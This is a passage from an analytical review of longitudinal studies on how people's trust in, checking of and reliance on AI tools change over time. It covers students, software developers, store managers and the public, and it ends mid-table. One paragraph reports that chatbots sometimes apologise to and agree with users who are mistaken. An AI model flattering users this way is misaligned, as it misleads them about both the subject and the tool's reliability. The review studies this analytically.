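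Participants also said how many of AI's results they thought were correct on simple, difficult and complex problems in general. Between the first wave and the third, the share who answered "all" rose from 22% to 48% for simple problems and from 16% to 36% for difficult ones. For complex problems, it was about 5% in both waves, with a temporary rise to 18% between them. Participants therefore seemed to distinguish between kinds of task, as the learning view predicts. But the study didn't test how often AI was right in each category, so it is unclear whether their beliefs became more accurate.

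Trust rose early and then levelled off. Participants rated AI's reliability at 4.1 out of 8 in the first wave, 5.0 in the second and 4.9 in the third. The share who felt able to check solutions to difficult problems rose from 86% to 91% and then fell to 68%. Nobody tested how well they could check, so they may have lost some of that ability through relying on AI, or they may have discovered that checking was harder than they had thought.

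### More ChatGPT and fewer textbooks

A much larger study measured only use. In a project based in Mainz, Trierweiler, Zlatkin-Troitschanskaia and colleagues surveyed students at nine German universities (*Changes in University Students' Media Use since the Introduction of ChatGPT*). They received 2,528 responses in winter 2023/24, 1,690 a year later and 674 in summer 2025. Students rated how often they used ChatGPT and other sources for their studies, from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day). Average ChatGPT use rose from 1.87 to 3.08 and then 4.29.

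Most of these responses came from different people each time. Only 507 students, a fifth of the original sample, took part in both the first survey and one of the later ones. Their ChatGPT use rose by 1.84 points on average, while their textbook use fell by 1.10, YouTube by 0.44, online news by 0.30 and Wikipedia by 0.18.

Students whose ChatGPT use rose more also cut back more on textbooks, by 0.36 points for each extra point of ChatGPT use. At that rate, the average rise in ChatGPT use would account for about 0.66 points of the fall in textbook use, or 60% of it. The researchers caution that other explanations are possible. For example, students may need textbooks less as they move on from introductory courses.

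Students who read fewer textbooks could miss ChatGPT errors that they might have noticed while reading the relevant chapter. But the survey can't distinguish a student who has stopped checking from one who used to read whole chapters and now opens the book only to check a doubtful answer. It also had no question about how reliable students thought ChatGPT was.

### Trust after ten days with a coding assistant

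Students' trust in a tool can rise even as they discover its mistakes. In spring 2025, Shah, Porter and colleagues gave three trust questionnaires to 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego (*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, 2025). About half had never used GitHub Copilot, the assistant in the study. The students answered before and after an 80-minute lecture that included a short Copilot exercise, and again after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

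Students' average trust in Copilot increased over the study. They said they trusted it more because they had seen it write correct code and had learned how it used the surrounding program. Incorrect suggestions were among the main reasons they gave for trusting it less. After the project, students felt more strongly that some tasks needed a competent programmer.

A student can believe without contradiction that Copilot is useful and that someone has to check its work. These beliefs may be well calibrated, but the researchers measured only trust and did not compare it with how often Copilot was right. The lecture is another possible explanation for the first change, because the instructor explained how language models work and showed Copilot completing an earlier course project, which may have led students to trust it more.

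Students in the study had to use Copilot for the project. This is an advantage over studies of voluntary use, because dissatisfied students couldn't drop out of the data by giving up the tool. However, the analysis included only students who answered all three questionnaires.

### Checking depends on the assignment

*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between assignments in students' checking of language model output over a semester. The study surveyed 96 of the 140 students in a US data analytics course after each of six assignments, three of them individual and three of them stages of a team project. Between 90 and 96 students responded each time, so few dropped out. Students reported on whichever language models they had used.

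In September, 82% of students used a language model for individual homework, as did 85% in October and 84% in November. But only 40% used one for the first team assignment, due the same day as the October homework. That assignment involved choosing a topic, research questions and data sources, with no programming. If the researchers had surveyed students only after the September homework and that team assignment, they might have concluded that students were abandoning language models.

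The answer "I did not verify the outputs" was also much more common for team work, making up 32.6% of responses about checking, compared with 7.4% for individual work. The researchers argue that working in a team makes students less careful with models. Students may have expected a teammate to check, or paid less attention because of deadlines.

However, reports of not using a model at all rose by almost as much, from 12.9% to 33.7%. If some of the students who hadn't used a model ticked "did not verify", part of the fall in checking is due to fewer students using models. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) avoided this problem by counting only students who had used a model. Between 0% and 8% of them reported no checking, depending on the assignment. About half used exactly two methods, such as reasoning through the answer and running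 tests.

In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less improvement in their ability to judge its accuracy. Both results are self-reported, and neither measures whether students catch errors. One interviewee who had received fabricated references now asked for a link to each paper and checked that the paper existed. The student had clearly learned from a failure, but checking that a paper exists won't show whether the model has misdescribed it.

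### Three years of a Python course

Course logs avoid some of the problems of self-reports. In *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 248 students at a Japanese university who took the same beginners' course in 2023, 2024 or 2025. All had access to a GPT-based assistant that recorded their conversations. The researchers classified a sample of the students' requests and judged whether the assistant's answers were correct.

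| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to write or complete code | 43% | 8% | 17% |
| Requests to check code | 8% | 52% | 23% |
| Assistant's answers that were correct | 100% | 97% | 96% |

By 2025 the most common request was for help with an error message (36%, up from 7% in 2023). Requests seem to have shifted from writing code to checking and repairing it. But requests to check code fell again after 2024, and each year had different students, so the shift doesn't show that anyone's habits changed. The 2023 sample may also be very small, because all its published percentages are multiples of 1/75. If it contained only 75 answers, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%, the rate found in 2025.

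Students learned whether their code worked from the course's automatic grader, not by asking the assistant to check it. They could submit each exercise several times, and their marks depended mostly on whether the program eventually passed all the tests. They therefore lost little by trusting the assistant and submitting the program to see if it passed. The same students might check much more carefully if only one submission counted.

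Students also made more requests in weeks with demanding topics and fewer at the beginning and end of the semester. Comparing the first week with the middle of the course would therefore suggest growing reliance, while comparing the middle with the last week would suggest declining reliance.

The assistant was so accurate that students had few chances to learn where it failed. A student in the 2025 class who made the average 4.75 requests a week for 14 weeks would have received about 66 answers, two or three of them wrong. A student who believed it was always right would have been only four percentage points too optimistic, but might not have known which kinds of question it tended to get wrong.

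### Students who drop out of the logs

Researchers who study logs often leave out the students who use a chatbot least. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) linked students' conversations with an AI assistant to their 17,190 code submissions in two years of a programming course. It included only students who wrote at least five prompts, which left 71 of the 166 enrolled. That cutoff makes sense for a study of how students seek help, but it would bias a study of calibration if some of the other 95 had tried the assistant, caught it making a mistake and given up.

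What happens after a mistake may also affect which students keep using a chatbot. Ammari and colleagues collected 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of heavier use the following week. Students who showed signs of strain, such as rewording prompts, expressing frustration or asking for clarification, were more likely to stop using it.

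The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT acknowledges a failure and repairs it. If so, some long-term users have seen many errors but didn't mind them. An apology is poor evidence that the chatbot was wrong, though, because chatbots sometimes agree with users who are mistaken. A student who objects to a correct answer and gets an apology may form false beliefs about both the subject and the chatbot.

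Continued use doesn't show that students believe a chatbot's answers. In the single-session experiment in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), students kept asking a chatbot for help even though it consistently produced incorrect solutions. The study attributes this to an inability to recognise the limits of language models, but some students may have recognised those limits and hoped the next attempt would work.

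### What a decisive classroom study would measure

A course would be a good setting for a study that could confirm the learning view. Students would repeatedly estimate how often a chatbot succeeds at each kind of task. Researchers could question every student, including those who avoid chatbots, and instructors could grade the chatbot's answers. Students would also estimate the chance that particular answers were right before finding out, so that researchers could measure discrimination as well as the calibration gap on each date.

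Earlier classroom studies have tried parts of this. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), teaching assistants graded the quiz answers of 182 students who had used ChatGPT-4 during three weeks of a university's peer-learning programme in autumn 2023. The quizzes covered five subjects, including mathematics, economics and public health. The students had only 315 conversations, fewer than two each on average, which is too few to follow anyone's progress. *RelianceScope* (2026) describes a system that stores chat messages with timed snapshots of students' code and flags edits that may have been pasted in. Researchers could use it to see whether students changed or tested the chatbot's code before submitting it, but they would need another method to record checks in books or with friends.

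To test whether feedback is what improves calibration, the researchers could randomly choose half the students to learn immediately which chatbot answers were wrong. The others would learn this later, but before the exam, so that nobody revised from false information. The study would also have to account for several other reasons students' behaviour changes during a course.

| Rival explanation | How the study could test it |
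|---|---|
| Deadlines leave less time for checking | Give randomly chosen groups different due dates |
| Later assignments are harder | Include problems of equal difficulty on every date |
| Marking rules make checking more or less worthwhile | Allow some groups several submissions and others only one |
| The company updates the model | Keep the same version, or grade its answers again after each update |
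| Disappointed students stop using the chatbot | Keep asking them for their estimates |

The chatbot would have to make enough errors to study. If it is wrong 4% of the time and 100 students each rate 60 answers, the class will see about 240 wrong answers, but each student will see only two or three. That is enough to measure how well the class spots errors, but not to tell which students have improved. The researchers could add 20 harder problems on each date, chosen so that the chatbot gets 30% of them wrong, which would give every student about six errors to find. They would have to report these results separately, because a student who expects the chatbot's everyday error rate of 4% would look badly overconfident on problems chosen because the chatbot often gets them wrong.

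## Workers followed over weeks and months

Software companies record who wrote each change to their code, who reviewed it and whether anyone later withdrew it, so researchers can follow the same employees for years without asking them anything. But nobody systematically marks the code right or wrong, and none of the workplace studies here compares workers' beliefs about an AI's answers with how often the answers were right. The studies measure trust, checking, reliance or output, except for one that measures the calibration of beliefs about how much time AI saves.

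### Three weeks with a coding assistant

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a trial led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether using GitHub Copilot changes what engineers think of AI coding tools. The researchers randomly assigned engineers who had never used Copilot to start using it or go without for three weeks, and also followed some existing users. Everyone kept a diary and answered the same questions before and after. The final sample had 106 people, including 35 new users.

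The new users' average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and they also found the tools more useful. Their trust did not change significantly, although the increase in their agreement that the tools generate correct code, from 2.71 to 3.0, was close to significant (p = 0.051).

The survey before the trial showed a similar pattern. Of the engineers who had already used Copilot, 86% thought AI coding tools were useful, compared with 44% of the others. Only about 20% of each group trusted the generated code, and most were neutral. Engineers could apparently enjoy and keep using a tool without deciding that its code was reliable.

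The trial was too small to rule out a modest change in trust. A rise of 0.29 points on one question just missed significance among 35 people, so a rise of 0.2 on another would probably have gone undetected. The engineers also had limited practice, because meetings and planning took up many of their days. Because the researchers never scored Copilot's suggestions, unchanged trust could mean that the engineers had judged Copilot correctly from the start or that they had learned nothing.

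The diaries contain a few signs of learning. One engineer concluded that the tool worked best on small, specific problems, to be improved step by step. Another received some unusually accurate suggestions and wondered whether several days' work on the same code was the reason. Engineers also complained of code that looked correct but wasn't, and the number who mentioned the need to verify code was slightly higher after the trial than before.

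### Twice as many changes, with fewer human reviews

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

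Active developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of the rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected all developers in the same month. They estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to grow with use. The continued growth may reflect people learning to use the tools better, or it may reflect improvements in the models during those months. The researchers could not separate the two. When they tested a month with no new model, they found an effect as large as for the real releases.

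The company's records also show how reviewing changed as AI-written pull requests grew to about 90% of the total.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

Although these percentages don't show it, the total amount of reviewing rose because the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests. If the first column describes early 2025, then for every 39 pull requests that received a human comment at that time, about 65 did by the end, and for every 11 that no human reviewed, there were about 99 by the end.

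The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared individual developers before and after they adopted AI. This is some of the best evidence that individuals change how they check work as they use AI, though it doesn't show why. Reviewers may have grown complacent, but they also had about twice as many pull requests to review. A reviewer can also read code carefully and still approve it without comment, and the researchers didn't ask reviewers how reliable they thought the code was.

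*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar change across 224 organisations with AI projects, where human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines of code. The decline affected pull requests with and without traceable use of AI, which suggests that trust in AI's work isn't the only cause, though some of those without traceable use may still contain AI-written code. According to the paper, the decline suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

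That study also shows how a changing sample can exaggerate a trend. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from about 50% to below 30%. Among repositories active throughout, it fell only to 40%.

### Whether flat revert rates mean that checking was adequate

Although reviews became thinner at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers merged hardly changed. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also hardly changed. The lost reviews may have been unnecessary, but these measures alone don't establish that.

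The merge rate is weak evidence for this, because lenient reviewers merge bad code too. Reverts are more informative, but they count only errors that someone has found and chosen to fix by undoing the change:

> share reverted = share with a defect × share of those defects found in time × share of found defects fixed by reverting

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 merged changes contain a defect, and the company finds 20 of them. Developers revert ten and patch ten. Later, 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect, but the company still finds only 20 and reverts ten. The revert rate is 1% both times, although undiscovered defects have risen from 30 to 80. Less checking can itself cause this if reviewers stop noticing old defects while reading new code.

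Several results favour the more reassuring explanation, that better models and automated reviewers may have made up for the missing human reviews, in which case cutting back was sensible. If much more bad code had got through, some of it should have caused visible problems, but developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written pull requests.

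However, the researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times as AI use increased, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Nobody knows whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. The researchers also warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

Data from other companies point to more errors. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes figures from Faros AI, an analytics company, on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 their output had increased, but bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. Developers who write more code will produce more bugs, but that doesn't explain the rise in incidents per pull request. Both sets of findings may be accurate, since He and colleagues chose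 a company unusually well suited to AI and measured different outcomes.

Many companies could not tell whether they check code well enough. LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and team leaders, and only 22% said their companies track defects found after release, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Without such records, reviewers get little feedback on whether code that runs also gives correct results.

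A company could estimate how often reviewers miss serious defects by auditing a random sample of the changes they approved without comment. If experienced engineers thoroughly examined 300 changes and found no serious defects, the true rate would probably be below 1%. If they found 30, reviewers would be missing many serious defects, whatever the revert rate.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

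METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared workers' beliefs with a measured result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The trial involved 16 developers and 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

| | Effect of AI on working time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
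|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The gap between what developers believed and what was measured shrank only from 43 percentage points to 39. Experience may have corrected their beliefs so little because they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Someone who finishes in 119 minutes knows that the code runs, but not that they would have finished in 100 minutes without AI.

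This is calibration about productivity, and it doesn't show whether developers knew which of the AI's answers were correct. A developer who reads ten suggestions, accepts the five good ones and rejects the five bad ones has perfect discrimination. But if reading and testing the suggestions takes 60 minutes and the good ones save 40, the developer loses 20 minutes, and may still feel faster because there was less to type.

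The result is now history, since it concerns tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. Some developers had also declined to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, so the tasks that remained may have been those where AI helped least. METR called its results "very weak evidence", as *Vibe Coding* notes. (The review describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged, apparently because it reads an 18% fall in working time as a slowdown.)

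If the 18% figure is roughly right, a returning developer who still believed the 2025 estimate of 20% would now be well calibrated, even if they had learned nothing, because the tools would have improved enough to make the old belief true.

### Store managers who moved in opposite directions

Averages can hide changes in individuals. In a study of 875 store managers who could delegate decisions to an AI system, researchers found signs that their willingness to delegate was polarising. Those who recognised the AI's capability were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role. The system supported business decisions and may not have been a chatbot.

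Nobody can observe willingness directly, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour with a hidden Markov model. Such a model assumes that each person is in one of a few unobserved states and may move to another state over time. It has two parts:

> chance of delegating now = depends on the manager's current state
>
> chance of each state next time = depends on the current state and on what has happened since

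Suppose managers are always in one of two states, either willing, when they delegate 80% of their stock orders, or reluctant, when they delegate 20%. If both states are equally likely at first, one delegated order raises the chance that a manager is willing to 80%. Three in a row raise it to 98%, assuming the manager hasn't changed state in between. After a long run of delegated orders, one undelegated order would therefore look like an exception, while several in a row would suggest that the manager had become reluctant.

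The second part of the model describes why managers change. Managers in this study continually appraised the AI's performance. Their appraisals affected their willingness to delegate, which in turn affected how they assessed the AI. A manager who delegates often and likes the results may delegate more. A disappointed manager may delegate less, and then has fewer results that could change their mind. If half of a group goes from delegating 50% of orders to 80%, and the other half drops to 20%, the average remains 50% although everyone has changed.

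The results concern how much managers relied on the AI. Managers who were more willing to delegate to it tended to perform better, which suggests that some reluctant managers were underestimating it. But better managers may be more willing to delegate, or the AI may work better in some stores than in others. If the AI does work better in some stores, managers who began delegating more and those who began delegating less could all be responding accurately to what they saw.

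### More use and less trust among software developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year but doesn't track the same respondents from year to year. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's website, blog or mailing list.

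The usage figures come from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). The trust figures come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and the distrust figures from Tech Brew (2025).

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy | View AI tools favourably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | – | – | over 70% |
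| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 31% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 60% |
| 2026 | new question | new question | new question | 62% |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 percentage points while trust in accuracy fell by 10. Stack Overflow says it introduced a neutral answer in 2025 and that this affected the results. A new neutral option could explain the fall in trust, but not the 15-point rise in distrust over the same period. In the 2024 figures, 26% of respondents expressed neither trust nor distrust, so some kind of neutral answer seems to have existed already.

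Trust might have fallen because developers discovered more errors, or because new users were already sceptical when they started. Suppose that 62 of 100 developers use AI and half of them trust it. The next year another 17 start using it, and only 10% of these newcomers trust it. The share of users who trust it falls from 50% to 41%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Within a single year, however, frequent users trusted AI more than occasional users did. In 2025, 49% of daily users trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). Use may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more. Neither result shows how well calibrated users were, because the survey didn't measure how accurate the tools were for them.

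### What developers mean by trust in 2026

The latest survey, from summer 2026, asked respondents when they trusted AI's output. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives 14,304 answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
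| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and calls the total, 87%, a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because a developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could say in 2026, without having changed their mind, that they trust output they can easily verify.

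The new answers also depend on how easy the output is to check and how much is at stake, not only on how accurate people think AI is. A developer who thinks AI is wrong 30% of the time may choose the first answer because testing the code takes seconds, while another who thinks it is wrong 2% of the time may refuse to use it for important decisions. The question is better than asking about trust in general for studying how people rely on AI, but it doesn't measure how often they expect errors.

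It also does not show whether they check. A January 2026 survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history), according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). The others may have checked only risky code, or relied on later tests and reviews. But their answers show why falling trust need not lead to more checking. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that general trust did not predict whether knowledge workers reported thinking critically.

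Developers can also spend more time checking code overall but less time on each line. In August 2026 the software company BairesDev surveyed 705 developers. Inc. Russia reports that the share who used AI for at least half of their code had risen from 12% to 42% in a year, and that 67% now spent more time checking AI's work. For example, if a developer receives three times as much AI-written code and spends twice as long checking it, the time per line falls by a third.

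### Years of programming are not years of AI use

Experienced programmers tend to be the most sceptical. The Decoder reported that 20% of veteran developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said they highly distrusted AI's accuracy. In a smaller Stack Overflow survey of almost 900 people in February 2026, 56% of experienced developers said they used AI at work every day, compared with 68% of those early in their careers. When learning something, experienced developers were about as likely to turn first to technical documentation as to AI, while other developers more often turned first to AI.

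A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found a similar difference. As IT之家 reported in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. Both groups could be right. If AI solves 70% of a set of problems, a beginner who solves 50% should rate its solutions above their own and an expert who solves 90% should not, even if both know exactly how reliable it is.

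These comparisons don't show the effects of long-term AI use, because a programmer with 25 years' experience may have started using a coding assistant last month, while one with two years' experience may have used one for their whole career. The veterans' distrust could come from recognising errors that beginners miss. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, knowledge of Python helped people find hidden defects. The distrust could also come from using the tools less, or from habits formed before the tools existed.

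A survey that recorded both years of programming and months of AI use could help separate these explanations, although survivorship would still affect the comparison.

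## The general public: panels, surveys and a month-long experiment

In one-off surveys of the public, frequent users usually trust chatbots more than occasional users do, as they did in the developer surveys. But when researchers in Germany followed about 1,000 Americans for ten months, participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI. These findings can both be true of the same people, and neither shows whether anyone became better calibrated, because nobody measured how often the AI was right.

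### Ten months of declining willingness to delegate

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research centre in Tübingen, ran six surveys of Americans at two-month intervals from September 2024 to July 2025 (*Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, 2026). It chose Americans because Apple was about to release its AI features in the US, according to Henestrosa's draft guide to the data, *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (2025).

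In *From Creepiness to Delegation*, Ehrhardt reports that participants were asked how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI system, how much they trusted it, whether they would let AI make decisions, and whether they intended to give it particular tasks. Some answers may not concern chatbots, because the institute's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* counted Siri and Alexa as AI.

The decline in willingness appears in an abstract published by WRKdefined, a podcast network. The abstract doesn't name the institute, but it describes the same design, with six waves over ten months and more than 1,000 Americans. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

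In *From Tools to Companions*, the institute's own researchers, Luther and Sarigül, report a similar trend. Participants' intention to use AI started high and then declined, with a small upturn. Luther and Sarigül had predicted that people would increasingly see AI as a social actor, but more and more saw it as a tool.

None of these summaries gives the size of the decline, and a panel this large can detect very small ones. Suppose individual changes on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With 434 people, the number Ehrhardt gives for the last wave, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of

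> 2.8 × 1.2 ÷ √434 ≈ 0.16 points

That would happen if one person in six moved down by a single point and everyone else stayed put.

It is also unclear whether trust fell. Ehrhardt measured trust in every wave, but his abstract describes the planned tests without giving their results. According to WRKdefined, people who trusted AI more were more willing to delegate to it, but willingness can fall for reasons unrelated to trust. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot writes well may still stop asking it for birthday messages because they want to use their own words.

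Willingness to disclose information depends heavily on privacy. In the small German panel described earlier, Hümmer and colleagues found that participants became more confident in AI's reliability but more cautious about the safety of their data. WRKdefined's abstract describes the American results as "a calibration process rather than simple habituation". That may be right, but delegation would also decline if people had grown too sceptical of an improving system.

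Trust and delegation were linked in the first wave. Luther and Kimmerle, in *Handing over the Pen*, asked all 1,007 participants how much AI help they wanted with eight personal and professional writing tasks. Those who found AI more trustworthy or more humanlike wanted more help. How intelligent they thought it was made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

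In an experiment with 397 people, reported in *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements*, participants found a more humanlike AI more trustworthy and adopted more of its text, particularly for professional tasks. A humanlike design can therefore raise trust and reliance even if the AI's answers are no more accurate. Participants also tended to underestimate how much of the finished text came from the AI. If people do the same outside the laboratory, surveys that ask them how much they rely on AI will give figures that are too low.

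### Who stayed in the panel

About half the participants had left by the last wave, according to Henestrosa's draft.

| Wave | Date | Participants | Share of first wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2024 | 1,007 | 100% |
| 2 | November 2024 | 768 | 76% |
| 3 | January 2025 | 658 | 65% |
| 4 | March 2025 | 611 | 61% |
| 5 | May 2025 | 564 | 56% |
| 6 | July 2025 | 514 | 51% |

Ehrhardt's figure of 434 for the last wave is probably lower than 514 because it counts only people who answered all six surveys, while the 514 would include people who had missed one. According to the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Data for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project* (2026), the institute at first invited only people who had answered the previous survey, but from the fourth wave it invited everyone from the first wave again.

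AI users made up 76% or 77% of participants in every wave, so users and non-users seem to have left at similar rates, but this doesn't show whether disappointed users left faster than satisfied ones. Henestrosa's notes also mention excluding non-users who had no intention of using AI, and list missing data on non-users in the first three waves as a limitation. If the exclusion also applied to people who gave up AI during the study, the panel lost the opinions of some of its most disappointed members, and trust and willingness could have fallen further than the remaining participants' answers suggest.

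### Frequent users report more trust

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. The students rated their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5.

| Students | Number | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT more than once a week | 75 | 3.43 |
| Use it about once a week or less | 40 | 2.85 |
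| Say they understand how language models work | 46 | 3.06 |
| Say they don't, or aren't sure | 69 | 3.35 |

Bouyzourn and Birch then estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Frequent users had about 3.1 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating. Students who said they understood language models had about 0.41 times the odds of those who didn't. These effects nearly cancel out, so a frequent user who says they understand the models would have only about 1.3 times the odds of an infrequent user who doesn't.

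If students learn how language models work by using them, practice could raise their trust directly but also lower it by improving their understanding. But the students reported their own understanding, and nobody tested it. The more cautious students may have judged the models more accurately, or they may just have trusted them less.

Students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and little for generating citations. Yet confidence in its citations was the strongest correlate of overall trust, which Bouyzourn and Birch interpret as automation bias. A less worrying explanation is that students who trust ChatGPT even with citations probably trust it with nearly everything else, so their overall trust would be high even if they checked every citation they used.

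Interviews with four of the students show that trust can rise or fall. Ishaan, a postgraduate, began to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found they didn't exist. Tom, an undergraduate, checked ChatGPT's answers, found them "accurate or close enough" and came to trust it more, though not for important tasks. Both compared its answers with something outside the conversation, which is how people improve according to the learning view.

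A survey of 1,044 social-media users in Poland, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, also found that trust in AI rose with frequency of use. Age may explain some of this. Among the 880 people who had used AI for health questions, those aged 25 to 34 rated their trust at 4.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.76 for those aged 65 and over. If younger people also use AI more often, trust would rise with use even if use had no effect on trust. People who had never used AI for health questions also rated their trust, and the paper notes that their answers may reflect general attitudes rather than experience.

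### How everyone's trust can fall while heavy users still trust more

Suppose 50 heavy users and 50 light users rate their trust on a seven-point scale, and then do so again ten months later.

| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Light users | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference between groups | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Any one of these surveys, taken alone, would show that heavy users trust AI two points more than other people do, which might suggest that use builds trust. Following the same people over time would show that everyone's trust had fallen, and both findings would be correct. The two-point difference may have existed before anyone used AI, because people who trusted it from the start had more reason to use it heavily.

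Survivorship bias can hide the decline when people who stop using AI also drop out of the surveys. If 40 of the 50 light users do this, the second survey will cover 50 heavy users at 5.5 and 10 light users at 3.5. Their average is 5.17, higher than the original average of 5, although nobody's trust has risen.

A panel can avoid this error by comparing only the 60 people who answered both times, each of whom lost half a point of trust. But it will still underestimate the decline if the people who left lost more trust than those who stayed. If each of the 40 who left lost a full point, the average loss across all 100 would be 0.7 points, but the panel would show 0.5.

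One pattern in the Tübingen panel appeared when people were compared with each other but not when the same people were followed over time. Klein and Utz, in *Tool or Social Actor*, analysed active users across four waves, with 617 in the first and 485 in the fourth. Within each wave, people who saw AI as a social actor found it more credible, apparently because they also enjoyed it more, felt more as if someone were present, and thought it more intelligent. Klein and Utz found no support for this explanation in changes within individuals. Someone who began to see AI as more of a social actor did not reliably go on to find it more credible through these same factors.

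Even a clear fall in trust can improve one person's calibration and worsen another's. Suppose heavy users first expect 90% of answers to be right and later expect 85%, while light users go from 70% to 65%. The model is right 80% of the time at the first survey.

| Calibration gap | First survey | Second survey, same model | Second survey, new model that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
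| Heavy users | +10 points | +5 points | −5 points |
| Light users | −10 points | −15 points | −25 points |

Losing five points of trust makes the heavy users better calibrated and the light users worse if the model is the same, but it leaves both groups underestimating the better model. Trust ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

### A month of judging news with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at the MIT Media Lab that lasted several weeks. Participants judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real or AI-generated fakes.

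Participants attended three sessions, at the start and after two and four weeks. In each, they first judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and was instructed to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
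|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with the same session's first judgements | +21.3 percentage points on average |
| New items after the chatbot conversations, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not statistically significant) |

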